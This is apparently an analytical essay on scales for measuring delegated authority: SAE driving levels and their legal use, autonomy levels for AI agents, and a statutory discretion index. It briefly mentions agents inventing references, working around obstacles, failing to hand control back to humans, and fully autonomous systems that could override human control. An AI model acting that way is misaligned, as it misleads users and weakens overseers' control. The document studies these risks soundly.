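The levels do not measure how many kinds of decision a vehicle makes or how many people it could hurt. Suppose the university extends the shuttle's route to every street in the city, and the shuttle can handle them all without help. Both numbers would increase greatly, but the shuttle would still be at Level 4. It would reach Level 5 only if it could drive anywhere in its region of the world that an ordinary driver could, in any conditions such a driver could manage. Level 4 therefore covers everything from a single loop to almost the whole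 road network.

SAE International describes a system's role and its operational design domain as "orthogonal", meaning that either can vary without the other, and says it combined them in one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature needs both its level and its domain, a pair SAE calls a usage specification. SAE also points out that driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have existed for decades. These shuttles are Level 4, but a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is technically much harder to build.

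The levels also leave out strategic decisions. Two of SAE's examples of Level 4 vehicles are a campus shuttle that follows a route set by its dispatcher and a delivery vehicle that must keep to certain roads but not necessarily to a set route. The delivery vehicle can have more choice of route, but it is still Level 4. In some fleets, software may choose the timing, the route and even the destination for purposes a dispatcher has set, and these choices don't raise the level either.

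Legal limits do not always lower a car's SAE level. A car that can drive on every road in the United States but may not cross into Canada or Mexico can still be at Level 5 if the reason is legal or commercial rather than technical. In this case, the level depends only on what the car is technically able to do. This is reasonable for classifying technology, but a measure of authority should count the restriction.

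### The case for the levels

The levels were meant to provide a shared vocabulary, and they have done so well. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the SAE committee's chair called J3016 "sort of the 'Constitution'" of driving-automation definitions, which other technical documents extend. In August 2026, for example, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on training people who assist driverless vehicles remotely. AVSC (2026) could define those vehicles as Level 4 and Level 5 without explaining the division of work again.

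The levels also separate driving by a person from driving by the system, a distinction the public needs to understand. Below Level 3, the person is driving, even with both hands off the wheel. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". According to the chart in *Levels of Automation*, published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, people at the lower levels drive and monitor. At Level 3, the system drives and the person must be available to take over, and at Levels 4 and 5 the person only rides.

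A finer measure might obscure the distinction between systems that require the driver to watch the road and systems that don't. A driver can remember whether she has to watch the road, but she can't look up a decimal score while driving.

At Level 3, the division between the person's role and the system's is less clear than it looks. The person may stop supervising but has to respond to the system's requests to intervene and notice obvious faults, such as a broken suspension, that may not trigger a request. If the car crashes four seconds after an alert, the level alone doesn't settle whether the person had long enough to respond. SAE International describes its levels as technical, not legal, so lawmakers have had to decide such questions.

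### Britain's self-driving test

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, chose not to base their proposed law on SAE's levels. In *Automated Vehicles: joint report* (2022), they argued that the law needs one clear boundary between features that assist a driver and features that drive. They recommended that a public authority classify each feature, because a manufacturer's own classification shouldn't determine who is prosecuted after a crash. They accepted that a car could count as self-driving even if it sometimes asks a person to take over, provided the request is clear and gives them enough time to respond.

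Parliament largely followed them in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A vehicle satisfies the Act's self-driving test if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally using that feature. It travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

The test doesn't mention levels. A Level 2 feature would fail because the driver has to monitor it. A Level 3 feature might pass or fail, depending partly on how much the person must notice without being alerted. A Level 4 feature could also fail, because the Act requires it to be safe and SAE's definition does not. The Act's benchmark for safety is careful and competent human drivers.

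Authorisation also specifies the feature's domain, which is the locations and circumstances in which it may drive, so a campus shuttle and a citywide one would have visibly different permissions. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the car is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. She keeps other duties, such as having insurance, and becomes responsible for the driving again if she ignores a request to take over for too long.

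Most of this scheme depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government said it would allow pilot self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and aimed to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

### Levels as legal categories

American regulators have used the levels more directly. In 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers Level 2 systems and, as a single group, the automated driving systems of Levels 3 to 5. A crash can be reportable if the system was in use within 30 seconds before impact, so a company must still report a crash that meets the other criteria if its system handed control back just before the collision.

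The reporting duties are heavier for Levels 3 to 5, and the order doesn't cover cars with only Level 1 features. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 kept this division but gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and it no longer required them to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. The level affects how much the regulator learns about a feature, which gives a manufacturer some reason to prefer a lower level.

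United Nations vehicle rules also treat supervised and unsupervised driving separately. According to S&P Global, one regulation covers advanced Level 2 systems, for which the driver stays responsible, and another covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, now at speeds of up to 130 km/h. Countries must bring the Level 3 rules into national law before anyone can use these systems on their roads, and only a few have done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

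Liability for Level 3 driving depends on each country's rules, so S&P Global's description of Level 3 as the point at which liability passes to the manufacturer is useful as a summary of the commercial risk but too simple as a statement of law. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series in 2026, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with two of its models. Liability alone does not explain this retreat. The systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways, so many customers might have refused them whoever was liable.

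China has gone furthest in making SAE-style levels into legal categories. It has issued separate mandatory standards for Level 2 systems, from January 2027, and for Levels 3 and 4, from July 2027. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that carmakers will bear some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4. Previously, they often escaped blame by arguing that a feature was only an assistant and that the driver hadn't paid attention. The standard for Levels 3 and 4 also requires the system to be as safe as an attentive and skilled driver, according to Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*. Britain adopted a similar performance test without using numbered levels.

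### Cars marketed above their level

In the best-known dispute about marketing, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with claims about what its cars could do and with the names of its driver-assistance features, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both features were at Level 2, so drivers had to supervise them. Tesla pointed to its warnings that drivers had to stay attentive.

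In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was misleading, but gave the company time to correct it before any suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla had already renamed the more advanced feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, the department announced that it would not suspend the licence because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The correction changed what Tesla told customers about their role, but the features remained at Level 2.

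Britain's Act tries to prevent such disputes by letting ministers reserve certain terms for authorised self-driving vehicles and by making it an offence to confuse drivers about whether a car can drive itself. In China, some carmakers had used the level numbers to exaggerate, advertising "L2.9 smart driving", according to City News Service. The label suggests a car that needs almost no supervision, but a Level 2 car needs continual supervision under SAE's definitions.

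Misunderstanding how much supervision a driving system needs can be fatal. In October 2025, a Changan car in an assisted mode failed to detect a broken-down lorry in its lane on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, and the collision killed a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and investigators named distraction and over-reliance on the system as the main causes. Some driver-assistance systems had monitored attention only by detecting small pulls on the steering wheel, which are weak evidence that the driver is watching the road.

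## How have levels been redrawn for AI agents?

SAE based its levels on a single task, driving, whose parts are well known. An AI agent may do work as varied as drafting a report and repairing a database, so there is no fixed list of subtasks to divide between person and machine. Researchers have instead based levels for agents on criteria such as the role left to the user, the structure of the program or the permission an organisation grants.

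### Levels that rise with capability

Morris and colleagues (2023) proposed an early scale as part of a scheme for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence. At level 1, AI is a tool that automates small parts of a task a human fully controls. At level 2, it is a consultant that plays a substantial role, but only when a human calls on it. At level 3, it is an equal collaborator. At level 4, it is an "expert" that leads the work while a human gives guidance or does subtasks. At level 5, it is fully autonomous.

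Lassiter and Bent include this scale in their September 2026 compendium, which groups methods of evaluating agents under five headings, including autonomy. They report that Morris and colleagues suggested systems would reach higher levels of autonomy as they became more capable. The scale also gives examples of risks at each level, from lost writing skills at level 1 to mass job losses at level 4.

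The link to capability makes the scale a poor measure of authority, since two firms can give the same model very different permissions.

The compendium also covers two later scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted SAE's levels to agents, from a system that does one automated task to one that does every task without oversight. The OECD uses four categories: the system only recommends, acts if a human approves, acts unless a human stops it, or acts without human involvement. These are close to levels 4 to 7 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, but the OECD leaves out that scale's later distinctions about what the system reports to humans.

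### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role, and they illustrate all five with the same agent. It runs on a frontier model that can operate a computer's graphical interface. It can browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares the computer with its user. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

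At L1, the user is an **operator**. She plans the research herself and judges which sources are reliable. The agent suggests queries when she opens a search engine, summarises a report if she presses a button, and suggests code while she charts a dataset. It acts only when she calls on it or approves its suggestion.

At L2, the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it, assigning the reading to the agent and keeping the hypotheses and data analysis for herself. They work in parallel and put their findings in a shared document. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells her, and she decides to skip the article. She can take over the agent's work at any moment, for example if it starts inventing references.

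At L3, she is a **consultant**. The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks her which literature deserves a closer look and whether its references seem sound. She can pause it, comment on its document and ask it to redo a step, but she may no longer be able to edit its work or take control herself. To drop a step, she has to tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan.

At L4, the user is an **approver**. Before the agent starts, she can list the actions that need her consent, such as logging in to a website. The agent shows her its plan without waiting for comments, and it chooses the datasets. It contacts her only when it cannot continue, needs a password, or needs her to confirm something important, such as the report's format. If she won't supply a key for an analysis tool, the agent changes the analysis.

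At L5, she is an **observer**. The agent produces the whole report, with code and charts, and works around any obstacle. She can read its activity log, but her only control is an emergency off-switch. The agent is still a delegate in the sense that she can revoke its authority by stopping it.

The name "approver" is a little misleading, because an L4 agent needs approval only for exceptions. An agent that needs consent before every action has low autonomy on this scale, so the clerk who approves each step of the payment agent's work is much closer to an operator.

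Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes expert work and L4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, rather than treating higher levels as better. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except perhaps in a closed environment or where a user's interventions would make the result worse. They leave open the hard problem of how an L4 agent can recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Another unsolved problem is that the user may stop paying attention and approve whatever the agent proposes.

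### Is autonomy separate from capability?

The running example supports the claim that autonomy is a design decision. The model, tools and environment stay the same at all five levels, so the differences must come from how the developer arranges the work. A developer can therefore keep a capable agent at a low level of autonomy.

An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability in roughly the way an employee's independence is separate from her skill. Her manager decides how often to check her work, but would be unwise to ignore how good she is at it. Similarly, a developer can put a weak agent at a high level, but it may not produce a useful report. Feng and colleagues say that a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. This is true, but it implies that capability limits the developer's choice of level.

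Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally. In these terms, the unsupervised calculator agent has high autonomy but low agency. A developer who wants to restrict an agent can therefore either remove a tool or add a request for approval.

An autonomy level describes only part of a system's authority. An unsupervised calculator and an unsupervised agent with access to a bank account are both at L5. These levels therefore need to be accompanied by a list of the system's tools, just as SAE's levels need to be accompanied by an operational design domain.

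Another gap arises because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user. The specialist could be at L2, constantly consulting the chatbot, while no human takes part in the work. The level measures an agent's independence from whoever made the request, which may be quite different from its independence from people.

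### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest using the levels in autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given a specific model, prompts, tools and environment. A government agency, a non-profit such as METR or a company could issue it. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a document arguing from evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests.

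A certificate would lapse when the agent changed in a relevant way. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval, so the developer would have to apply for renewal. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. This might help them avoid a team of only L1 agents, which would all wait for instructions, or only L5 agents, which might communicate so little that nobody could steer them.

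Certificates might also correct a weakness in AI companies' safety frameworks, some of which treat an agent's ability to complete certain tasks on its own as a warning sign. Suppose an L5 agent can earn money by itself, while an L4 agent needs a user's approval at one point. Such a framework would flag only the L5 agent, even though the two pose similar risks if the user only has to click a button.

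Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" for finding an agent's level. The tester sets a threshold for success, such as 90% of tasks, and lets the agent work alone. If the agent reaches the threshold, it is at L5. Otherwise, the tester reruns the tasks with the help typical of L4, such as approvals. The tester adds more help in each round until the agent succeeds, then uses a log of the help to assign the level. Placing an agent at L1 would take five rounds, so a tester may start from a guess at the level.

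This procedure seems to make an agent's level depend on its capability again. Suppose an agent working alone scores 95% on expense claims but only 60% on tax returns, which rises to 90% when it can consult its user. It is at L5 for expense claims and L3 for tax returns, although its design is the same. An agent that never asks for help and usually fails is also hard to place, because by definition it has a great deal of autonomy but it can't pass the test for L5. A certificate that limits autonomy needs evidence of whether the agent stops when it should, and success rates don't provide this.

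Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed inspecting an agent's code instead. Feng and colleagues accept this as a preliminary check that takes few resources, but say it misses how the agent and user interact.

### Control over the program

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, base their levels on how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls. Their five levels are easiest to follow in a program that handles a shop's email:

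- **Simple processor:** the model summarises a message, which has no effect on what the program does next.
- **Router:** the model decides whether the message goes to the complaints queue or the orders queue.
- **Tool call:** the model picks a function that the developers wrote, such as issuing a refund, and fills in the details.
- **Multi-step agent:** the model decides what to do next and when to stop, using the functions available.
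- **Fully autonomous agent:** the model writes new code and runs it.

At the fourth level, people still decide which functions the system can use, but at the fifth they do not. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build systems with complete freedom to write and run code, because such systems could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

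They examined research papers, industry surveys, case studies and news articles for one value at a time. They concluded that some risks, such as inaccuracy, come from the underlying model and grow with autonomy. For other values, such as helping users, greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks. They argue that risk tends to rise with the level, but they didn't measure how often systems at each level cause harm.

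The scale has a more basic problem as a measure of delegated authority. Mitchell and colleagues describe higher levels as needing both less input from users and less code from developers, but these don't always go together. A router that sorted thousands of benefit claims overnight into "pay" and "reject" with nobody watching would be at the second-lowest level. A program that writes code and runs it only after a user has read every line would be at the highest level, if the table is read literally. Most people would say the router has more authority. The scale better measures whether people fixed the list of possible actions in advance.

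### Permission from an organisation

The Allowed Autonomy Levels of Zheng and colleagues come closest to measuring authority directly, because they record what an organisation permits:

- **A1, "hands on":** the agent carries out a limited task each time a person calls it.
- **A2, "instructions on":** the agent gives advice, and people carry it out.
- **A3, "eyes on":** the agent carries out a workflow under supervision. Its actions need approval, or must be reversible, or must come with safeguards that limit the damage.
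- **A4, "mind on":** people set goals and limits in advance but don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones.
- **A5, "mind off":** people set policies, and the agent makes operational decisions within them.

Reviewers first place the system on a separate capability scale from C1, which includes simple image recognition, to C5, which means running a whole operation. The capability level caps the permitted autonomy level. The reviewers then choose a lower autonomy level if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

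Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use at ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its capability is rated C4, but it has permission only for A3 because a faulty repair could corrupt other data. The company could run it at A2, where people make the repairs, without reassessing its capability. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. Its capability is rated C3, but it is limited to giving advice, at A2. If it recommended the wrong size of equipment, nobody could undo the mistake once the equipment was in the well.

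The lowest levels are in a strange order. An A1 agent can delete a folder when told to, while an A2 agent can only recommend deleting it, though it has more influence over the decision. Sheridan and Verplank's original list has a similar irregularity. A3 is also very broad, covering both agents that need approval for each action and those that act freely as long as someone can reverse the result.

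Zheng and colleagues criticise the user-role scale for lacking a procedure to assess capability and consequences. The criticism is fair if the scale is meant to help decide how much autonomy to permit, but weaker if it is only meant to describe how much a user takes part.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm?

*Levels of Autonomy* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scale for cases where a court has to decide whether the user or the developer is responsible for harm caused by an AI agent. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) is a policy brief that develops the proposal and sets out five levels. It uses Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as a model for moving responsibility away from a person who no longer has control.

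An agent's level depends on how broad its functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can access outside tools and websites. The brief bases its legal argument on negligence, which usually requires people to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. A user who can't control an agent can do little to prevent the harm it causes. As a rule of thumb, the brief keeps liability with the user at levels 1 to 3 and shifts it away from the user at levels 4 and 5, although its summary says the shift begins at level 3.

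The brief suggests that strict liability may be appropriate for level 5 agents, which would make someone pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. For level 4 agents, whether strict liability is appropriate could depend on whether the agent has safeguards, such as approval for payments.

A rule like this could encourage carelessness, because users could escape liability by choosing the most autonomous agent available and giving up control of it. Soder and colleagues recognise this problem and would still require users to take care in choosing and deploying agents. That seems right, because handing over authority is a decision that someone should answer for.

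The brief also predicts that developers would add better controls to reduce their liability. They might, but they would also have a reason to add approval buttons that nobody uses properly, since these could keep an agent at a level where the user is liable.

Soder and colleagues acknowledge that making the levels usable by courts is a key challenge. The calculator agent, for example, has narrow functions and little access to the outside world, which suggest a low level, but nobody supervises it, which suggests a high one. A court would probably learn more from these three facts than from a single level based on them.

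### One coding agent on four scales

The four main scales differ in what they keep constant and who applies them:

| Scale | What it holds fixed | What moves a system up a level | Who assigns the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| User roles | Model, tools and environment | The user takes part less | The developer chooses it, and a third party could certify it |
| Control over the program | Nothing | The model controls more of the program and eventually writes its own code | Nobody in particular, because the level follows from the program's structure |
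| Allowed Autonomy Levels | The system's assessed capability | The organisation accepts less supervision and less reversible actions | The organisation that deploys the system, after a risk review |
| Liability scale | Nothing | Functions and access become broader, and the user has less control | Courts, insurers and regulators would apply it |

Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, shows how differently the scales can rate the same agent. Suppose a software firm gives Devin bug reports. Devin looks up documentation online, edits a copy of the firm's code and runs tests. A programmer supervises the work and must approve the result before it reaches customers.

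Feng and colleagues placed Devin at L4, based on public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025. They put Microsoft Copilot at L1 and GitHub's Copilot Agent at L3.

Devin writes and runs code, so it reaches the top level in the table by Mitchell and colleagues. But elsewhere in the article they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". If the firm's restrictions work, Devin is only semi-autonomous by that definition. Almost all coding agents raise this problem, and the scale can't classify them reliably until someone settles which definition applies.

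On the scale of permitted autonomy, this arrangement fits A3 because a programmer supervises the work and can reverse changes to the code. Zheng and colleagues put advanced coding agents at C4, so the firm could consider A4. On the liability scale, Devin is around level 3 or 4. It decides how to fix a bug and can use the web, but it works in one field and starts when the firm gives it a task. The uncertainty matters because the brief's line between user and developer liability falls between these two levels.

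A 4 on one scale has no fixed relation to a 4 on another, so differences in the numbers themselves matter little. A more serious difference is that the same change can affect each scale's level differently. If the firm disconnects Devin from the internet, the user-role level stays the same as long as the programmer's role does. The liability level may fall because Devin has less access, while the permitted level may rise because the firm may now feel safe enough to stop supervising.

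If the firm instead makes Devin ask before every command, the user-role level falls sharply. The permitted level can stay at A3 because A3 already includes actions that need approval. Devin would still be at the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' table as worded.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that send emails, manage files and run commands on a computer. It placed them at only L2 on the L0 to L5 scale from Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). To reach L3, an agent must recognise when a task is beyond it and hand control to a human, which these agents couldn't do reliably. The scale is a sensible way to grade competence, but it is backwards as a measure of authority, because an agent that deletes files without knowing when to ask has at least as much freedom as one that knows its limits.

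### Several levels in one session

It is unclear what it means to give a product a level when the same person can use it in several roles. In one morning, a programmer might accept a one-line suggestion from a coding assistant, plan a larger change with it and leave it to repair failing tests. On the scale of user roles, she would have been an operator, then a collaborator, then an approver.

Certificates offer a partial answer because they state a maximum. The assistant would be certified for L4, which would also cover its behaviour earlier in the morning. A regulator who wants to know the most an agent may do without its user might need nothing more. But the maximum shows little about how much authority the programmer handed over that morning.

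*Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) rates an agent by its lowest level instead. A research agent that reaches Level 3 in experiments but only Level 2 in reasoning and forming hypotheses counts as Level 2. This makes sense if the level is meant to guarantee competence in every area. As a measure of authority, the lowest level is much worse than the highest, because it could reflect an agent's most restricted permission and leave out its most dangerous one.

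Zheng and colleagues attach the permitted level to a deployment, so the firm can change the level without reassessing the system. They expect that individual workflows in the field-report system could move to A3 while the rest stay at A2.

*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) takes this further in a prototype for directing work at a mine. The operator can choose, for each agent and each class of situation, whether the agent suggests an action, acts after approval or acts automatically. Agents can act automatically only when the action is reversible and someone has authorised it in advance. A human dispatcher handles anything irreversible or critical to safety. The current prototype relies on the autonomy settings to enforce these limits, so a mistake in the settings could remove them. The intended design adds an independent layer of safety rules.

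The best evidence for the objection comes from *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes the development of an AI model. Nine of the project's main contributors each used a five-level scale to rate AI's autonomy in 11 kinds of research and development work. Running experiments and deploying the model reached L4, at which AI plans and carries out work within goals and limits set by people. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at L2 and never went above L3. The contributors were judging their own project, so the exact levels are open to doubt, but the differences between tasks are large enough that any single level would misdescribe some of the work. *ZGCM-1* recommends describing autonomy task by task.

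The objection therefore applies to giving a whole product one level, but not to using levels for separate tasks. SAE likewise assigned levels to features instead of cars. This is harder for AI agents. A driver knows when she switches on cruise control, but a coding assistant can move from suggesting a change to making it within a single request, so someone has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Rating tasks separately also gives each product a set of levels, and two sets often can't be ranked without weighting the tasks.

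### Adoption and validation in 2026

Some recent frameworks have adopted these scales or built on older ones. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is separate from the ARC scheme for robots, uses the five user roles to help sort a company's own agents into risk tiers, with stricter controls at higher levels. It summarizes L5 as the level at which the user can only monitor the agent. Feng and colleagues also require an emergency off-switch at that level, which leaves the agent with considerably less authority than it would have if nobody could switch it off.

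*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) derives five levels, AL0 to AL4, from four dimensions of authority. It matches each level to an approximate range on the Sheridan–Verplank scale. This mapping helps readers compare the two scales but doesn't test either.

Adoption suggests that people find levels convenient, but it doesn't show that independent assessors would give the same agent the same level. *ZGCM-1* comes closer to testing this, because nine people rated the same kinds of work, though all of them belonged to the same project. Zheng and colleagues made consistency between reviewers one of their design principles, but they leave the study of how reviewers' judgements vary to future work.

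## How does a statutory discretion index work?

Epstein and O'Halloran's discretion index for American statutes combines many small judgements into one score. These judgements include whether a provision delegates authority and whether a law requires public hearings. Other political scientists have adapted the method to European Union law, but they disagree about how to count constraints.

### Why Congress delegates more in some laws than in others

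*Delegating Powers*, the book that sets out Epstein and O'Halloran's theory, opens with the closure of military bases. In 1976, members of Congress who resented earlier closures required a full environmental study before any new ones, and closures stopped for 12 years. By the late 1980s, closing bases was expected to save between $2 billion and $5 billion a year. But legislators rarely pass laws that take benefits from a few districts, and the Democratic majority feared that the Defense Department would pick bases in Democratic districts.

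In 1988, Congress therefore let an independent commission draw up the list. The defense secretary had to accept or reject the whole list, and Congress could then block it only by passing a resolution against all of it. The commission named 86 bases for closure, and the House voted overwhelmingly to let the list stand.

Congress settles other matters in minute detail. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, for example, merged 14 tax brackets into two and left the executive almost nothing to decide. Epstein and O'Halloran explain the difference by comparing Congress to a firm that can make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. When Congress delegates, it loses some control, but it draws on officials' expertise and gives legislators fewer chances to trade votes for wasteful local projects.

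On this theory, airline safety is a good candidate for delegation. It requires expertise, Congress and the president both want fewer accidents, and failures are easy to detect. Tax policy is a poor candidate because legislators gain politically by granting tax breaks to well-organised groups.

The nondelegation doctrine is the American legal principle that Congress may not give away its power to make laws. Supporters of a stricter version argue that Congress delegates broadly to avoid responsibility for hard choices. If they are right, important laws should delegate a lot of authority and constrain it very little. Epstein and O'Halloran predicted that discretion would instead vary with circumstances. It would be lower when the president's party did not control Congress, and higher when the subject was complex or when the committee that handled the bill had unusual political views. To test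 these predictions, they needed to score how much discretion each law gave.

### What the coders record

The sample began with 267 important enactments from 1947 to 1990 that the political scientist David Mayhew had listed for a different study. Epstein and O'Halloran added the important laws of the next Congress (1991 to 1992). They then removed treaties, constitutional amendments and laws without an adequate summary in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that covers Congress, which left 257 laws.

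Their coders worked from these summaries and counted each major provision in them as one provision, so the summaries' editors indirectly affected the score by deciding what to include and how to divide it. The laws had 45 major provisions on average, with a range of 1 to 674.

The coders then counted the provisions that delegate discretionary authority to the executive. For example, the Clean Air Act of 1970 delegated authority by requiring industries to use the "best available control technology" and letting the Environmental Protection Agency decide what "best" meant. If Congress had instead limited the concentration of benzene in the air to one part per million, officials would have had to enforce that limit even if they disagreed with it.

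Counting provisions this way doesn't record how much choice each one leaves. A law might let officials set support prices for crops between 60 and 90 percent of a benchmark price, or it might let them set any price. Epstein and O'Halloran discuss limits like the 60 to 90 percent range as a direct way to restrict an agency, but either version would count as one delegating provision. None of their constraint categories records the width of the range either.

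The last part of the coding is a list of 14 kinds of constraint. Epstein and O'Halloran chose them after surveying research on how Congress controls agencies and reading the laws in their sample. The table shows how many laws in the sample contain each kind.

| Kind of constraint | What coders look for | Share of laws |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking requirements | Procedures for making rules or deciding cases, beyond those of general administrative law | 79% |
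| Reporting requirements | A duty to report on rulemaking | 55% |
| Time limits | An expiry date for delegated authority | 50% |
| Spending limits | A maximum the agency may allocate to an activity | 50% |
| Exemptions | A group, product or interest that the regulation doesn't cover for a period | 46% |
| Appointment limits | Restrictions on appointments beyond the need for the Senate's consent | 32% |
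| Consultation requirements | A duty to consult someone before a final decision | 29% |
| Appeals procedures | A way for people harmed by a decision to appeal | 26% |
| Compensation | Extra time or another concession for those who bear the costs | 16% |
| Legislative veto | A power for Congress alone to cancel a regulation afterwards | 13% |
| Legislative action required | A need for Congress to approve a decision before it takes effect | 12% |
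| Public hearings | An explicit duty to hold them | 12% |
| Executive action required | A need for another agency or the president to approve a decision | 11% |
| Direct oversight | A review of the agency by an outside body, such as an audit | 7% |

The most common constraints are procedural, while approval requirements are fairly rare. The coding records only whether a constraint is present. The office manager with 20,000 euros to furnish a new floor faces five of these constraints: a spending limit, a time limit, an approval rule, a reporting duty and a duty to consult. She would still face five if the firm cut her budget to 2,000 euros, although she would have far fewer desks to choose from.

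### The formula

The delegation ratio, r, is the share of a law's major provisions that delegate authority. The constraint ratio, f, is the number of kinds of constraint present, divided by 14. Discretion, d, is what remains of the delegation ratio after subtracting the effective constraints:

effective constraints = r × f

d = r − (r × f) = r(1 − f)

The index multiplies the constraint ratio f by the delegation ratio r before subtracting it from r, so the constraints can never remove more than the law delegated. Subtracting f from r directly would give the average law in the sample negative discretion, because the average constraint ratio is 0.31 and the average delegation ratio is 0.28. Epstein and O'Halloran also wanted delegation and constraints to be in the same units, and the result to be a continuous measure between 0 and 1.

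The multiplication also makes the strong assumption that each kind of constraint removes one fourteenth of the authority the law delegates, so an agency subject to all 14 would be counted as having no discretion. In practice, an agency that had to consult, report, hold hearings and meet every other requirement might still have a good deal to decide.

Epstein and O'Halloran's coding of the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which put the results of international trade negotiations into American law, shows how the formula works. The act has 59 major provisions, 24 of which delegate authority, and it contains seven of the 14 kinds of constraint.

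r = 24/59 ≈ 0.41

f = 7/14 = 0.50

d = 0.41 × (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.20

The score follows the authority delegated for some small changes to the act but not for others. If Congress adds a provision that gives the president a new power, with no new kind of constraint, the delegation ratio becomes 25/60 and the score rises from 0.203 to 0.208, as it should.

Now suppose the new power comes with a duty to hold public hearings, and nothing else in the act requires hearings. The constraint ratio rises to 8/14, and the score falls to 0.179. The president has kept all the old powers on the old terms and gained another, yet the index shows a loss of discretion. This is because the formula applies the hearings requirement to the whole act, although the requirement restricts only the new power.

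The score can also fall when nobody's authority has changed. If Congress added 11 provisions of definitions and technical corrections that delegated nothing, r would become 24/70 and d would fall to 0.17. The index therefore fails the ordering test in some ordinary cases. It reliably rises when Congress adds a delegating provision without a new kind of constraint, but it can fall when Congress adds a constrained power or a provision that delegates nothing.

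### Do the 14 constraints deserve equal weight?

The formula gives a duty to report the same weight as a requirement to get Congress's approval. In *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran defend equal weights with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying variables that could account for which constraints tend to appear in the same laws. If one variable accounts for most of the pattern and the constraints are all related to it about equally, a simple count of constraints is a good estimate of that variable, and complicated weights would add little.

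This is a reasonable defence of using the count to summarise how constraints occur together, but a weaker defence of the idea that they restrict an agency equally. Reporting duties and approval requirements, for example, could often appear in the same laws and still differ greatly in how much they restrict an agency.

Equal weights matter more when the laws being compared have different mixes of constraints, such as when one law requires only reports and hearings and another requires only approvals. Franchino and colleagues accept that some constraints restrict officials more than others, but they consider weighting them differently much harder in practice than it first appears.

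### What the scores look like

The average score for the 257 laws is about 0.18. Twenty-five laws score zero because they delegate no authority, and only nine score above 0.5. Epstein and O'Halloran conclude that Congress delegates in moderation and uses procedures to restrict the authority it delegates, contrary to the fears of those who want a stricter nondelegation doctrine.

The average is weak evidence for this conclusion because it depends heavily on the formula. If each constraint removed half as much authority as the formula assumes, the same coding would produce an average of about 0.23. A single vague phrase, such as "best available control technology", can also give an agency more power than dozens of routine provisions. The index is better for comparing laws than for showing whether Congress delegates a little or a lot.

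Most of the laws at the bottom of the ranking are unsurprising, such as the admission of Alaska as a state, the public holiday for Martin Luther King Jr. and a ban on cigarette advertising on television. Others are long and complex but leave officials little discretion, such as the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981, which has 80 major provisions. Laws on taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage appear repeatedly at the bottom. Laws near the top tend to deal with defence, the environment or health.

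Epstein and O'Halloran use these lists both as a first check that the index is plausible and as support for their theory that Congress keeps control of policies that bring political benefits. The lists are weaker evidence for the theory if the same pattern is also a reason to trust the index.

### Laws that score 1.00

Two laws have the maximum score of 1.00. One is a 1961 appropriation for aid to Latin America. The other is the Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969, which removed a restriction that had prevented the president from choosing draftees by lottery. To get this score, a law must delegate authority in every major provision and contain none of the 14 kinds of constraint, which is much easier for a very short law.

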